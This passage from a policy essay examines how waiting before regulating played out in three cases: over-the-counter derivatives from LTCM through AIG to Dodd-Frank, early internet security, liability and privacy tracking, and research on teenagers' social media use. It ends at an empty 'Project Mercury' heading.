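Regulators had relied on lenders to restrain hedge funds. Days before officials visited the failing fund, Greenspan testified that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". A Federal Reserve survey of large banks around the start of the year had found the banks' procedures adequate. When examiners looked again after the rescue, they found that banks had trusted the partners' reputations without getting proper information about the fund's positions, and that creditors had not understood its size until days before it nearly collapsed. Examiners had previously concentrated on each bank's largest exposures, and the fund was not among them at any bank. Much of the fund's business also went through affiliates of securities firms that the SEC and the CFTC had no power to examine.

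The near-collapse therefore provided public evidence on the disputed question of whether private firms could police this market on their own. Yet in October 1998, weeks after the rescue, Congress adopted the restriction on the CFTC that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had proposed in June. The legislation limited the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until 30 March 1999 and froze the legal status of existing swaps.

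The moratorium's official purpose was to give the working group time to study the market, but in March 1998 Rubin had declined on the group's behalf to study dealers' sales practices, pointing out that it had no budget of its own. Born noted that the study Rubin and his colleagues proposed three months later was much larger. In July, the CFTC had promised not to issue new rules before Congress reconvened in 1999, except in an emergency. The moratorium therefore delayed the CFTC by only a few months beyond its own promise, but it showed that the agency would struggle to act when the group's other three members opposed it.

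After the rescue, the working group published *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* in April 1999, which identifies excessive borrowing as the main problem. The group recommended requiring more disclosure to regulators about the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms, but Greenspan declined to endorse this. GAO recommended that Congress consider going further by letting the SEC and the CFTC examine those affiliates and set capital standards for them. GAO records this recommendation as implemented only through the changes that followed the 2008 crisis.

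### The 2000 Act

By November 1999 Born had left office, and her successor joined the rest of the working group in a unanimous report. The members found "no compelling evidence" of problems with privately negotiated swaps that would justify regulating them under the futures law. They argued that the users were sophisticated, that few of the contracts were susceptible to price manipulation, and that federal agencies already oversaw most dealers directly or indirectly. They recommended excluding these swaps from the futures law and legalising regulated clearing houses for them. They also warned against designing rules for electronic trading systems that were still developing, because the rules might be wrong.

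These were reasonable points about the market as it stood. Interest-rate and currency contracts made up 98 percent of it by notional value, and most dealers belonged to banks or securities firms. But nobody had to report trades, so the lack of evidence of problems was little reason to believe there were none. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets knew that a few dealers belonged to insurers and other companies that neither banking nor securities regulators supervised. It recommended continued monitoring and no new law because these dealers had a small share of the market and their trading partners seemed to be keeping them in check.

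The group said that regulation might become necessary in future but made little provision for it. Williams (1999), a White House economist, noted in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* that the group's report left open who would regulate the market if the need arose.

Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. It excluded most financial swaps between large parties from the futures law, barred the SEC from regulating swaps as securities except to punish fraud and similar abuses, and overrode state laws against gambling and unlicensed trading. It also permitted regulated clearing. Congress went beyond the working group's advice by largely exempting energy contracts. The Act ended most of the legal uncertainty, but the CFTC could no longer respond to new evidence by adding conditions through its own rulemaking, as it could under the 1993 exemption. It now needed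 an act of Congress. In the two-period example, this raised e, the chance that nobody can pass a rule later.

The notional value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008, or about 30 percent a year. Before the Act, the narrower group of contracts in the CFTC's release had grown by about 45 percent a year between the end of 1994 and mid-1997. Critics often attribute the later sevenfold increase to the Act, but the Act probably had less effect on the market's growth than on what regulators could do about it. The mix of contracts also changed. Credit default swaps, a tiny part of the market in 1999, grew from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to about $58 trillion three years later.

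### What regulators could not see in 2008

American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, owned a derivatives dealer of the kind the working group had decided only to monitor. The dealer sold credit default swaps on about $79 billion of securities tied largely to mortgages. That was roughly 0.01 percent of the notional value of all over-the-counter derivatives in June 2008, so the market's total size was a poor indicator of where the danger was.

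Because AIG had a top credit rating, its customers did not ask for margin at the start. Many of the contracts instead required AIG to hand over collateral if the securities lost value or AIG's own rating fell. As the securities lost value, Goldman Sachs made the first large demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007. After rating agencies downgraded AIG in September 2008, it could not meet the demands for collateral, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to the company.

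AIG had a federal supervisor by then, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it had acquired a savings bank. The office's former director later told investigators that in September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liabilities on credit default swaps were. The office had the legal power to ask, so the lack of a swaps regulator cannot fully explain why he did not know.

Uncertainty was just as damaging when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the day before AIG's rescue. Traders feared that sellers of credit default swaps on Lehman would owe as much as $400 billion. When the parties settled in October and offset what they owed one another, only about $5.2 billion changed hands. Publishing the net positions earlier could have calmed that fear. Dealers had been recording credit default swaps in a central database since 2006, but its operator did not publish regular totals until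 November 2008.

Lehman's failure also allows a rough comparison of cleared and uncleared swaps. The London clearing house took over a Lehman portfolio of interest-rate swaps with a notional value of $9 trillion and closed it out within weeks, using only part of the margin Lehman had posted. Lehman also had hundreds of thousands of other derivatives contracts with thousands of counterparties, and some of the resulting disputes lasted for years. The comparison is biased in favor of clearing because the cleared swaps were simple and easy to price. Even so, it suggests that clearing could work under severe stress for the most common kind of swap.

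### Did derivatives cause the crisis?

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis, and the commission's ten members split in its 2011 report. Six concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, and called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born was one of the six, so the majority included a party to the original dispute.

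The majority described three mechanisms. First, credit default swaps made risky mortgage securities easier to sell, because buyers could insure them. Second, banks used the swaps to build synthetic securities, which copied the risk of existing mortgages and let more investors bet on the same loans. Third, when house prices fell, AIG's obligations and the contracts linking large firms spread losses and fear.

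Peter Wallison, a dissenting commissioner, blamed government housing policy, which he said had encouraged 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages. He said the commission had found no evidence, except in the case of AIG, that credit default swaps had spread the crisis by linking firms. The small settlement on Lehman's swaps supports this view. The economist René Stulz similarly argued in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (2010) that the swaps did not cause the crisis's most dramatic events and that the swaps market worked well for much of the crisis's first year. Mark Calabria of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *Did Deregulation Cause the Financial Crisis?* (2009) that deregulation had not caused the crisis, and pointed to low interest rates and federal support for the mortgage market.

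The sceptics are right that derivatives did not create the bad mortgages. Most over-the-counter derivatives were interest-rate and currency contracts, which had little to do with the crisis. Someone also gains whatever a derivative's seller loses, so synthetic securities did not simply add to the financial system's total losses. But they did change who bore those losses, which mattered a great deal because AIG was one of the losers. Wallison treats AIG as an exception, but this is an unconvincing defence of the rules because regulators need to find the exceptional firm before it fails. A rule on swaps might still not have saved AIG, which also lost heavily by lending out its insurers' securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage assets.

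### What the wait taught regulators

Delaying regulation could have failed to produce evidence even if derivatives were harmless, because information about individual positions stayed mainly inside the firms. Central banks published market totals from the late 1990s, but these did not show which firms had sold protection to whom, or whether the sellers could pay.

Regulators learned some things without new legislation. In 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in 14 large dealers because many credit derivative trades still lacked signed confirmations. The dealers cleared most of the backlog over about the next year and supported the central database that opened in 2006. This informal approach worked for a problem that the dealers also wanted to solve, but it did not reveal AIG's position.

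The public evidence that emerged, chiefly from the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, had little effect on the rules. Rubin later told the inquiry that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that strong objections from the financial industry were "insurmountable" at the time. If that is accurate, better evidence alone would probably not have changed the outcome in 2000. But Rubin had a reputation to protect. According to the notes from 1998, he made the industry's case to Born, though he also agreed with the substance of what the CFTC was doing.

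Nobody can know what the CFTC would have done if the other agencies had let it continue. The release contained only questions, and AIG's large sales of protection on mortgage securities were still years away. The most plausible early result was a duty to keep records and report positions. If that duty had covered credit default swaps, it would have had a fair chance of exposing a seller like AIG. A general requirement to post margin would have made AIG's business much more expensive. Either rule would have faced the dispute over jurisdiction, and firms could have moved some trading to London, where AIG's dealer already had an important office.

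Reporting would have helped the sceptics too. Wallison could cite the small payments on Lehman's swaps only because the database operator released the figures after the panic had begun. Earlier data might have shown that most of the market was safe, which would have let a regulator concentrate on the few risky firms.

### Clearing and reporting since 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those based on individual securities. It requires parties to report swaps to data repositories that regulators can inspect. It also requires them to clear standardised swaps and, in many cases, trade them on regulated platforms. Many of the remaining swaps are subject to margin requirements. The fear that business would move abroad had weakened by then, because the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had agreed on similar reforms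 in 2009.

Congress dealt with legal reliance by treating old and new contracts differently. Firms had to report swaps that predated the Act but did not have to clear them. The Act also stated that no swap between eligible parties would become void merely because it failed to meet certain legal definitions. These provisions closely resemble the narrow remedy available in 1998.

Practice then changed quickly. By the CFTC's estimates, parties cleared about 15 percent of the swaps market by notional value in December 2007 and about 75 percent of transactions by the end of 2014, less than two years after the first clearing requirement took effect. Some of the shift began earlier, when regulators pressured dealers after the crisis. The speed suggests that dealers had the necessary systems or could build them, and that technical lock-in was therefore weak, at least for standard contracts. But permission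 to clear had not been enough. The 2000 Act allowed regulated clearing, and no American clearing house handled credit default swaps until March 2009. One likely reason is that dealers profited from private trading because it made it hard for customers to compare prices.

Dealers began reporting interest-rate and credit swaps to repositories at the end of 2012, but the data were hard to use because firms described the same kind of trade in different ways. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, complained that the agency's staff could not use the data to find the "London Whale," a JPMorgan trader whose credit derivatives had cost the bank more than $6 billion the year before. The CFTC rewrote its reporting rules in 2020, and the new rules took effect in December 2022. Dealers began reporting swaps under the SEC's authority only in November 2021. A regulator that introduces a reporting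 requirement during a crisis may therefore wait years for evidence it can use.

Several older practices survived. In 2012 the Treasury exempted the most common currency contracts from the clearing and trading requirements, and parties clear only a small share of currency derivatives. Most companies that use swaps to manage ordinary business risks can choose not to clear those swaps. Firms can negotiate customised contracts privately, and a small group of large banks still dominates dealing.

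The industry also won the repeal of part of Dodd-Frank. The law had required banks to move certain riskier swaps out of the subsidiaries that hold insured deposits. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to relax this requirement came from Citigroup's suggestions. Congress repealed most of the requirement in December 2014 through a clause in a government spending bill, before the banks had fully complied.

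## The early internet: security, liability and tracking

While Congress was removing swaps from their regulator's authority, American officials were deciding how the law would treat the internet. The network's engineers had built it with little protection against hostile users. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post. Of these three issues, privacy was the only one on which officials deliberately chose to wait. The White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, left online privacy mainly to industry.

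### Security flaws in the early network

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, use the internet as a warning about delay. They argue that its early protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, suited a small community of users who trusted one another. They cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and recommended better security. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He wanted to count the computers on the internet, but the worm compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the government did not reform the network's security. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws were locked in by the time businesses and the public had joined.

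The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars, published a scathing reply to the draft of this argument. The group argues that no regulator could have known what to secure in the mid-1970s, when the internet protocol did not exist, personal computers were not on sale and the Bell telephone monopoly was intact. The 1976 article blamed badly organised operating systems, not networks. The group adds that central control would have let telephone companies protect their revenue and authoritarian governments keep out unwelcome information. It cites OSI, a set of government-sponsored network protocols that lost to the internet's own.

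Email and routing are better examples of lock-in than the worm, which spread through bugs in Unix programs and by guessing passwords. Programmers published fixes for it within days. The 1982 email standard let senders give any return address they liked. The internet's routing system lets a network claim to be the route to addresses it does not own, and in 2008 a Pakistani company that meant to block YouTube at home knocked it offline in much of the world. Engineers have had a cryptographic remedy for the most common form of this error since about 2012, but it did not cover half of all routes until 2024, partly because a network gains little from checking routes until others do the same.

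Other weaknesses were easy to correct late. The share of web pages that Chrome users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about half in 2016 to around nine-tenths by 2020. Browser makers had started to label unencrypted pages as insecure, and a nonprofit gave away the certificates that sites needed. No regulator required any of this. A few companies could bring about this change on their own, which nobody could do for routing.

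The reply is convincing about 1975 but less so about 1988. By then federal agencies were paying for the network's main long-distance links and could have made security a condition of connecting, much as NIH attached containment rules to its grants. Bommasani and colleagues do not show that anyone had suitable conditions ready, or that safer protocols would have prevented much of today's cybercrime, a good deal of which is ordinary fraud.

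The government did make one early technical choice when it required federal agencies, from 1990, to buy equipment that supported the OSI networking protocols. Agencies kept using the internet protocols anyway, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. This supports the view that officials choose technologies badly, but the requirement lasted only five years.

The two sides disagree more about foresight than about lock-in. The Internet Governance Project accepts that choices made in ignorance constrain better-informed people later, but thinks people can anticipate problems three or four years ahead at most. Even that much foresight would be enough to follow Collingridge's advice and favour designs that are easy to correct.

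### Section 230 and the Zeran ruling

In the early 1990s American courts gave websites a reason not to moderate what users posted. A federal judge ruled in 1991 that CompuServe, which did not screen posts, was no more responsible for a libel than a bookshop would be. In 1995 a New York court held that because Prodigy screened posts for offensive language, it was a publisher and so liable for its users' libels.

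Congress responded within a year. Section 230, part of a telecommunications law of February 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of what someone else has posted. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. It overrides conflicting state law, but its protections do not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims. Congress therefore legislated early rather than delaying, although the law worked as an explicit exemption.

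The text left open whether a service could be liable for a harmful post once someone had reported it, as a bookshop can be if it knowingly keeps selling a libellous book. Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online settled the question. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the dead and gave Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements but was soon receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. America Online removed the first post, but more appeared. Zeran argued that the company had become liable once he had complained.

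A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1997. It reasoned that a service facing liability after every complaint could not investigate them all, so it would remove whatever anyone objected to. Other courts followed the ruling, and the immunity came to cover much more than the problem that had prompted it.

Legislators had other options, and used one of them for copyright. A 1998 law protects websites from liability only if they take down infringing material after a complaint. The European Union adopted a similar principle in 2000 for illegal content generally. Large platforms grew under both systems, so liability after notice was workable. But the court's fear was also justified. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined copyright complaints sent to Google and found that about 30 percent looked questionable.

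### The exception for sex trafficking

By 2025 Congress had cut back Section 230's immunity only once. Members had introduced dozens of other bills since 2019, and presidents of both parties had criticised the law. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided a case about the law without interpreting it.

The law's survival is only partly a sign of lock-in. Lobbying partly explains it, because companies had built businesses on hosting posts that nobody checks in advance. The United States also wrote a similar protection into its 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. But the law's critics disagree about what should change, since many Democrats want platforms to remove more content and many Republicans want them to remove less. Repeal would also achieve less than its supporters hope, because the First Amendment would still protect much of the speech they dislike.

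The exception came in 2018 and concerned Backpage, a classified advertising site that traffickers used to sell children for sex. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the site from victims' lawsuits. Senate investigators subpoenaed the site's internal documents and reported in January 2017 that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a person was under age and then published the advertisements. The main internet trade association dropped its opposition to a bill to narrow that protection after winning changes, and the Senate passed it by 97 votes to 2. The law let victims and states sue sites that knowingly assisted trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a site to promote prostitution.

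Congress was able to amend Section 230 once evidence from inside a company came out and the industry stopped resisting, but it is doubtful that the change helped. The FBI seized Backpage days before the president signed the amendment, using criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked. GAO reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once and that no court had yet awarded damages under the law. Craigslist closed its personal ads to avoid the risk of liability, and other sites moved abroad, where American investigators found it harder to get evidence. Many sex workers said they had lost a way to screen clients. A narrower amendment might have done better, but Congress had little experience of adjusting the law in small steps.

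### Leaving privacy to industry

Online tracking began with the cookie, a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise the browser later. A third-party cookie comes from another company, usually an advertising firm with content on many sites, which can then follow the browser from one site to the next. Engineers saw the danger early, and in February 1997 the body that writes many internet standards told browser makers to reject most third-party cookies unless the user chose to accept them. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, ignored the instruction. An alternative was therefore available before online advertising became a large industry. American companies spent $267 million on online advertising in 1996 and about a thousand times as much in 2024.

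In July 1997 the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which made it American policy that the private sector would lead and government would encourage companies to regulate themselves. The *Framework* argued that rules would be out of date by the time they took effect because the technology was changing so fast. The White House promised that if self-regulation failed to protect privacy, "we will reevaluate this policy". President Clinton told agencies to follow the framework's principles (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

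The framework urged countries to agree quickly that online trade should be free of tariffs, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". It did not mention that companies might come to defend the absence of privacy rules in the same way.

### What the FTC learned by counting

In March 1998, the FTC tested self-regulation by having 40 staff members spend two weeks examining more than 1,400 websites. In a representative sample of 674 American commercial sites, 92 percent collected personal information, 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it, and about 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy.

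The FTC was most worried about children's sites. Of 212 such sites, 89 percent collected personal information from children and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. The FTC asked for a law, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act within months. The act requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

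For adults, the FTC recommended giving self-regulation more time, and *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999) repeated that recommendation. *Privacy Online* (2000) describes a more careful survey that the FTC ran in 2000, covering a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. One group of staff recorded what each site collected and printed its privacy statements. A second group checked whether other companies were trying to place cookies. A third compared the statements with four principles: telling people what a site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their data, and keeping it secure. Mary Culnan of Georgetown University had run similar surveys in 1999.

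| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample, any privacy statement | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites, any privacy statement | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Broad sample, statements touching on all four principles | not measured | 10% | 20% |

The rise from 14 to 88 percent exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure covers commercial sites in general and the later ones cover only busy sites. The figures for the busiest sites are a fairer comparison. The FTC also used lenient criteria. It counted a notice that an order form was secure as a privacy statement, and it credited a site with a principle if the site applied it to any of the data it collected. Even by these criteria, only 41 percent of the random sample met the first two principles. Only 8 percent displayed a seal from a programme meant to enforce self-regulation, and about half of the sites with a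 seal failed to cover all four principles.

Third parties tried to place cookies at 57 percent of the random sample and 78 percent of the busiest sites. Most of the sites that allowed this did not disclose it.

In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a general privacy law. The law would set out the four principles in broad terms and let an agency write and update the details. Orson Swindle dissented, accusing the majority of giving "skewed descriptions" of a survey that showed steady progress. Thomas Leary argued in a partial dissent, *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), that clear notice would usually be enough and that any law should cover offline business too.

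Waiting had produced useful public evidence at low cost, but the surveys could show only what companies promised, not what they did with the data. The FTC has long had the power to order firms to file special reports. When it used this power on nine data brokers in 2012, it learned that one of them held 3,000 categories of data on nearly every American consumer.

### The reversal of 2001

Congress had not acted by the time President Bush appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris. In his October 2001 *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris withdrew the agency's support for a general privacy law, saying it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable one. His best evidence was a 1999 law that required banks to send customers privacy notices, most of which were barely comprehensible. He also thought it odd to regulate online data more strictly than offline data, and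 wanted better figures on costs and benefits. The FTC would instead enforce existing law, with 50 percent more to spend on privacy.

In *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda*, Anthony (2001) replied that the chairman had not made the case for abandoning the request and that industry as a whole was still failing to regulate itself. No new survey had appeared in the meantime. Muris cited the old one incorrectly, saying that only 2 percent of sites had any kind of privacy notice in 1998. The correct figure was 14 percent, so his mistake made the progress since then look greater than it was.

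The doubts about notices were well founded. Under the alternative, however, the FTC could punish a company for breaking its privacy promises but could not require most companies to make any. Muris also hoped that P3P, a standard that let browsers read privacy policies automatically, would give people more control. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked 33,139 sites that used P3P's short form and found errors in the policies of about a third.

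The reversal is weak evidence of political entrenchment. Industry had opposed the law, but an election had also changed who ran the agency, and Muris gave reasons that a disinterested official might accept. By 2025, Congress still had not passed a general privacy law despite serious attempts in 2022 and 2024, and obstruction was a more likely explanation. Those bills had repeatedly stalled over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

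The children's law gives some idea of what the 2000 proposal might have achieved. Congress let the FTC fill in the details, and in 2013 the agency extended the rules to cookies that track children across sites. But early enforcement was light, with penalties of around $35,000, and the age limit stayed at 13, which Congress set in 1998, long before social media raised new concerns about teenagers. Children are also an unusually sympathetic group, so Congress's quick action for them does not show that it would have protected adults if the FTC had asked in 1998.

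### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a second attempt to protect privacy through voluntary measures. Users could switch on a browser setting that sent every site a signal asking it not to track them. The FTC endorsed the idea in December 2010. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari had adopted the signal by the following spring, and Chrome added it in 2012. In February of that year, the main advertising trade group promised at a White House event to respect the signal by the end of the year.

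Sites were not required to obey the signal, however, and nobody had agreed on what obeying it meant. Some advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted ads but wanted to keep collecting data. Then Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting did not reflect users' choices, and the trade group left the negotiations in 2013.

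Those negotiations took place at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. It closed the project in January 2019, after a late attempt to adapt the signal to European consent rules (W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*). The final version of W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* explains that too few companies had adopted the system to justify going further.

Technical lock-in cannot explain this failure, because browser makers added the signal quickly and sites could easily have read it. A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, works much the same way but has legal force in California, where businesses must treat it as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included failing to honor the signal.

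### Why third-party cookies survived

Safari and Firefox stopped most tracking through third-party cookies years ago. Google, which owns both Chrome and the largest online advertising business, said in 2020 that it would remove these cookies from Chrome within two years. It planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let advertisers target groups of users without following individuals. After delays, Google decided in July 2024 to keep the cookies (Fortune, 2024). In April 2025 it also dropped a planned prompt asking users to choose whether to allow them (Hunton, *Google Announces Next Steps for Privacy Sandbox and Tracking Protections in Chrome*). Six months later Google said it would retire most of the replacement tools because few companies used them (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

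Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026 and found that 75 percent still used traditional third-party cookies. The FTC's figure in 2000 was 57 percent. It came from a different kind of sample, so the comparison is not an exact measure of growth, but the practice has clearly not declined. Of the 265 organisations that had registered to use the restricted replacement tools, only 41 were using any of them at the end.

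Competition law contributed to this outcome. Google's rivals in advertising depended on third-party cookies, while Google had plenty of data from its own services. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that removing the cookies would weaken competition, and in 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google about how it would remove them. The British data protection regulator was "disappointed" that the cookies would stay, as AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* reports. The CMA released Google from its commitments in October 2025 because there was no longer a plan to supervise.

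The persistence of third-party cookies is a stronger case of lock-in than the failure of Do Not Track. Browsers work without these cookies, so the obstacle to removing them was the number of businesses that relied on them. In 1997 a default setting in two browsers could have prevented that dependence with little disruption. By the 2020s the same change threatened the rivals of Google, a dominant company, which gave a regulator a good reason to slow it down. But Google also profited from the existing system, so it is unclear how hard it tried to remove the cookies.

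### What European data protection law changed

The European Union regulated early, adopting a data protection directive in 1995, when the commercial web was new, but enforcement was weak and tracking spread there too. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, defined consent more strictly and allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

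In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, for European visitors. Sites tended to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, which benefited Google and Facebook. Both effects had largely disappeared by the end of the year, though some of the change persisted in advertising. The quick initial drop suggests that sites could easily have reduced tracking, but they seem to have resumed it when heavy fines did not follow.

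Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. The company could no longer track about 12 percent of them, presumably because they refused consent. The remaining visitors were easier to follow over time and worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. One explanation is that people who used to delete their cookies, and so looked like new visitors each time, had now opted out.

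The law also had drawbacks beyond advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues estimated that European firms came to store 26 percent less data than comparable American firms. Storing less data is a disadvantage for the firms but also one of the law's aims, and neither study estimates the value of the privacy people gained.

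Asking for consent has not ended tracking either. Grib and colleagues visited sites from a European server, accepting cookies on some visits and refusing them on others, and still found traditional third-party cookies on most sites. Some advertising tools ran even after a refusal. This supports Muris's doubts about laws based on notices. A general American law in 2000 would probably have produced more notices and opt-out links but reduced tracking only modestly, unless the agency in charge had later used its power to tighten the rules.

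### How much growth did light rules bring?

The internet industry grew quickly under the American approach, and defenders of that approach credit it with the growth. The FTC's 2000 report put spending on internet advertising at $4.6 billion in 1999, more than double the year before, and by then about 90 million Americans were online. But growth slowed sharply in 2001 without any change in the rules, and cheaper computers and plentiful investment had contributed to the boom. Europe produced fewer large platforms under stricter laws, but it also had less venture capital and a market divided by language.

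The early internet also grew up in a partly regulated market. From 1968, American regulators forced the telephone monopoly to let customers attach other companies' equipment to its lines. That equipment later included the modems that connected homes to the internet. Without that rule, the telephone company could have decided who offered online services.

Section 230 is the strongest case for light rules. A small site that let strangers post reviews or videos could not have afforded to defend a lawsuit over each complaint, and making sites liable for posts once they had been notified of a complaint would have led many of them to delete lawful posts.

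The evidence on early privacy regulation points in both directions. *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) found that after European countries restricted tracking in the 2000s, banner advertisements there became about 65 percent less effective at getting people to say they would buy a product. Similar restrictions in the United States would have reduced the income of sites that relied on advertising. But the FTC cited an estimate that privacy worries had cost online shops as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999, when their total sales were between $20 billion and $33 billion. That estimate relied on surveys, and many of the people surveyed later shopped online without the law they had said they wanted.

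## Social media and children: evidence the companies held

The FTC could count privacy notices because anyone can visit a website. People outside a social media company cannot see what its app shows a particular 14-year-old, or give half its users a different version and compare the results. This limited what the United States could learn by delaying regulation. Facebook opened in 2004, and twenty years later the country still had no federal law on how social media companies should design their products for teenagers. The children's privacy law covered only those under 13, and Section 230 blocked many lawsuits. By 2023, up to 95 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used social media.

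### What outside researchers found

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the public research in December 2023. According to their *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health*, the studies did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though the committee thought it could harm or help individuals. One reason for the uncertainty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (2023), is that by the time researchers finish following a group of teenagers on one app, the teenagers may have moved to another that did not exist when the study began.

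Much of the research compares heavy and light users in surveys, and researchers can get different answers from the same surveys. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2022. They separated social media from television and games, analysed girls separately, and dropped control variables that social media might itself affect. They found a link for girls that was several times stronger. Neither analysis can show whether heavy use or unhappiness came first, since unhappy teenagers may go online more. Both also depend on teenagers' estimates of their own use, which often differ widely from companies' logs.

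Experiments avoid these problems by assigning people at random to stop using social media. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran the largest ones, described in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) and *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They paid American adults to deactivate their accounts before an election and then asked how they felt. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

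| Experiment | Participants | Time away | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | about 1,700 | four weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | six weeks | 0.06 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | six weeks | 0.04 |

An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. An exploratory analysis suggested that most of the Instagram effect came from women under 25. But all the participants were at least 18, and they left while most of their friends stayed.

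*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studied whole groups of students by using the different dates on which Facebook reached American colleges from 2004. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Facebook then had no phone app or endless video, so the figure may not apply to today's products. In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Critics replied that he had combined very short breaks from social media with breaks of several weeks.

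### What Facebook asked its users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), leaked thousands of internal documents. The best known came from a survey of 22,410 people in six countries about Instagram, which the company owns. Among teenage girls with body image problems, about a third said Instagram made the problems worse, and 22 percent said it made them better.

Facebook replied that it was "simply not accurate" to say this research showed Instagram was toxic for teenagers, according to The Verge's *This is Facebook’s internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) notes that most users in the leaked research found Instagram helpful or neutral. *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, a commentary on the slides, notes that the slides do not show causation. These objections are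 fair, because people who blame a product for a feeling may be wrong about its cause.

The objections are much weaker for events that users can report directly. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) describes a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users led by Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who spoke out publicly in 2023. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13 percent reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the past week and 28 percent reported seeing bullying.

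Facebook also ran experiments, including Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on posts to see whether this would relieve pressure on teenagers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the test did not change overall well-being, though Instagram later let users hide the counts. Harvard's Shorenstein Center catalogued the leaked studies and found 70 distinct recommendations in them.

### Project Mercury

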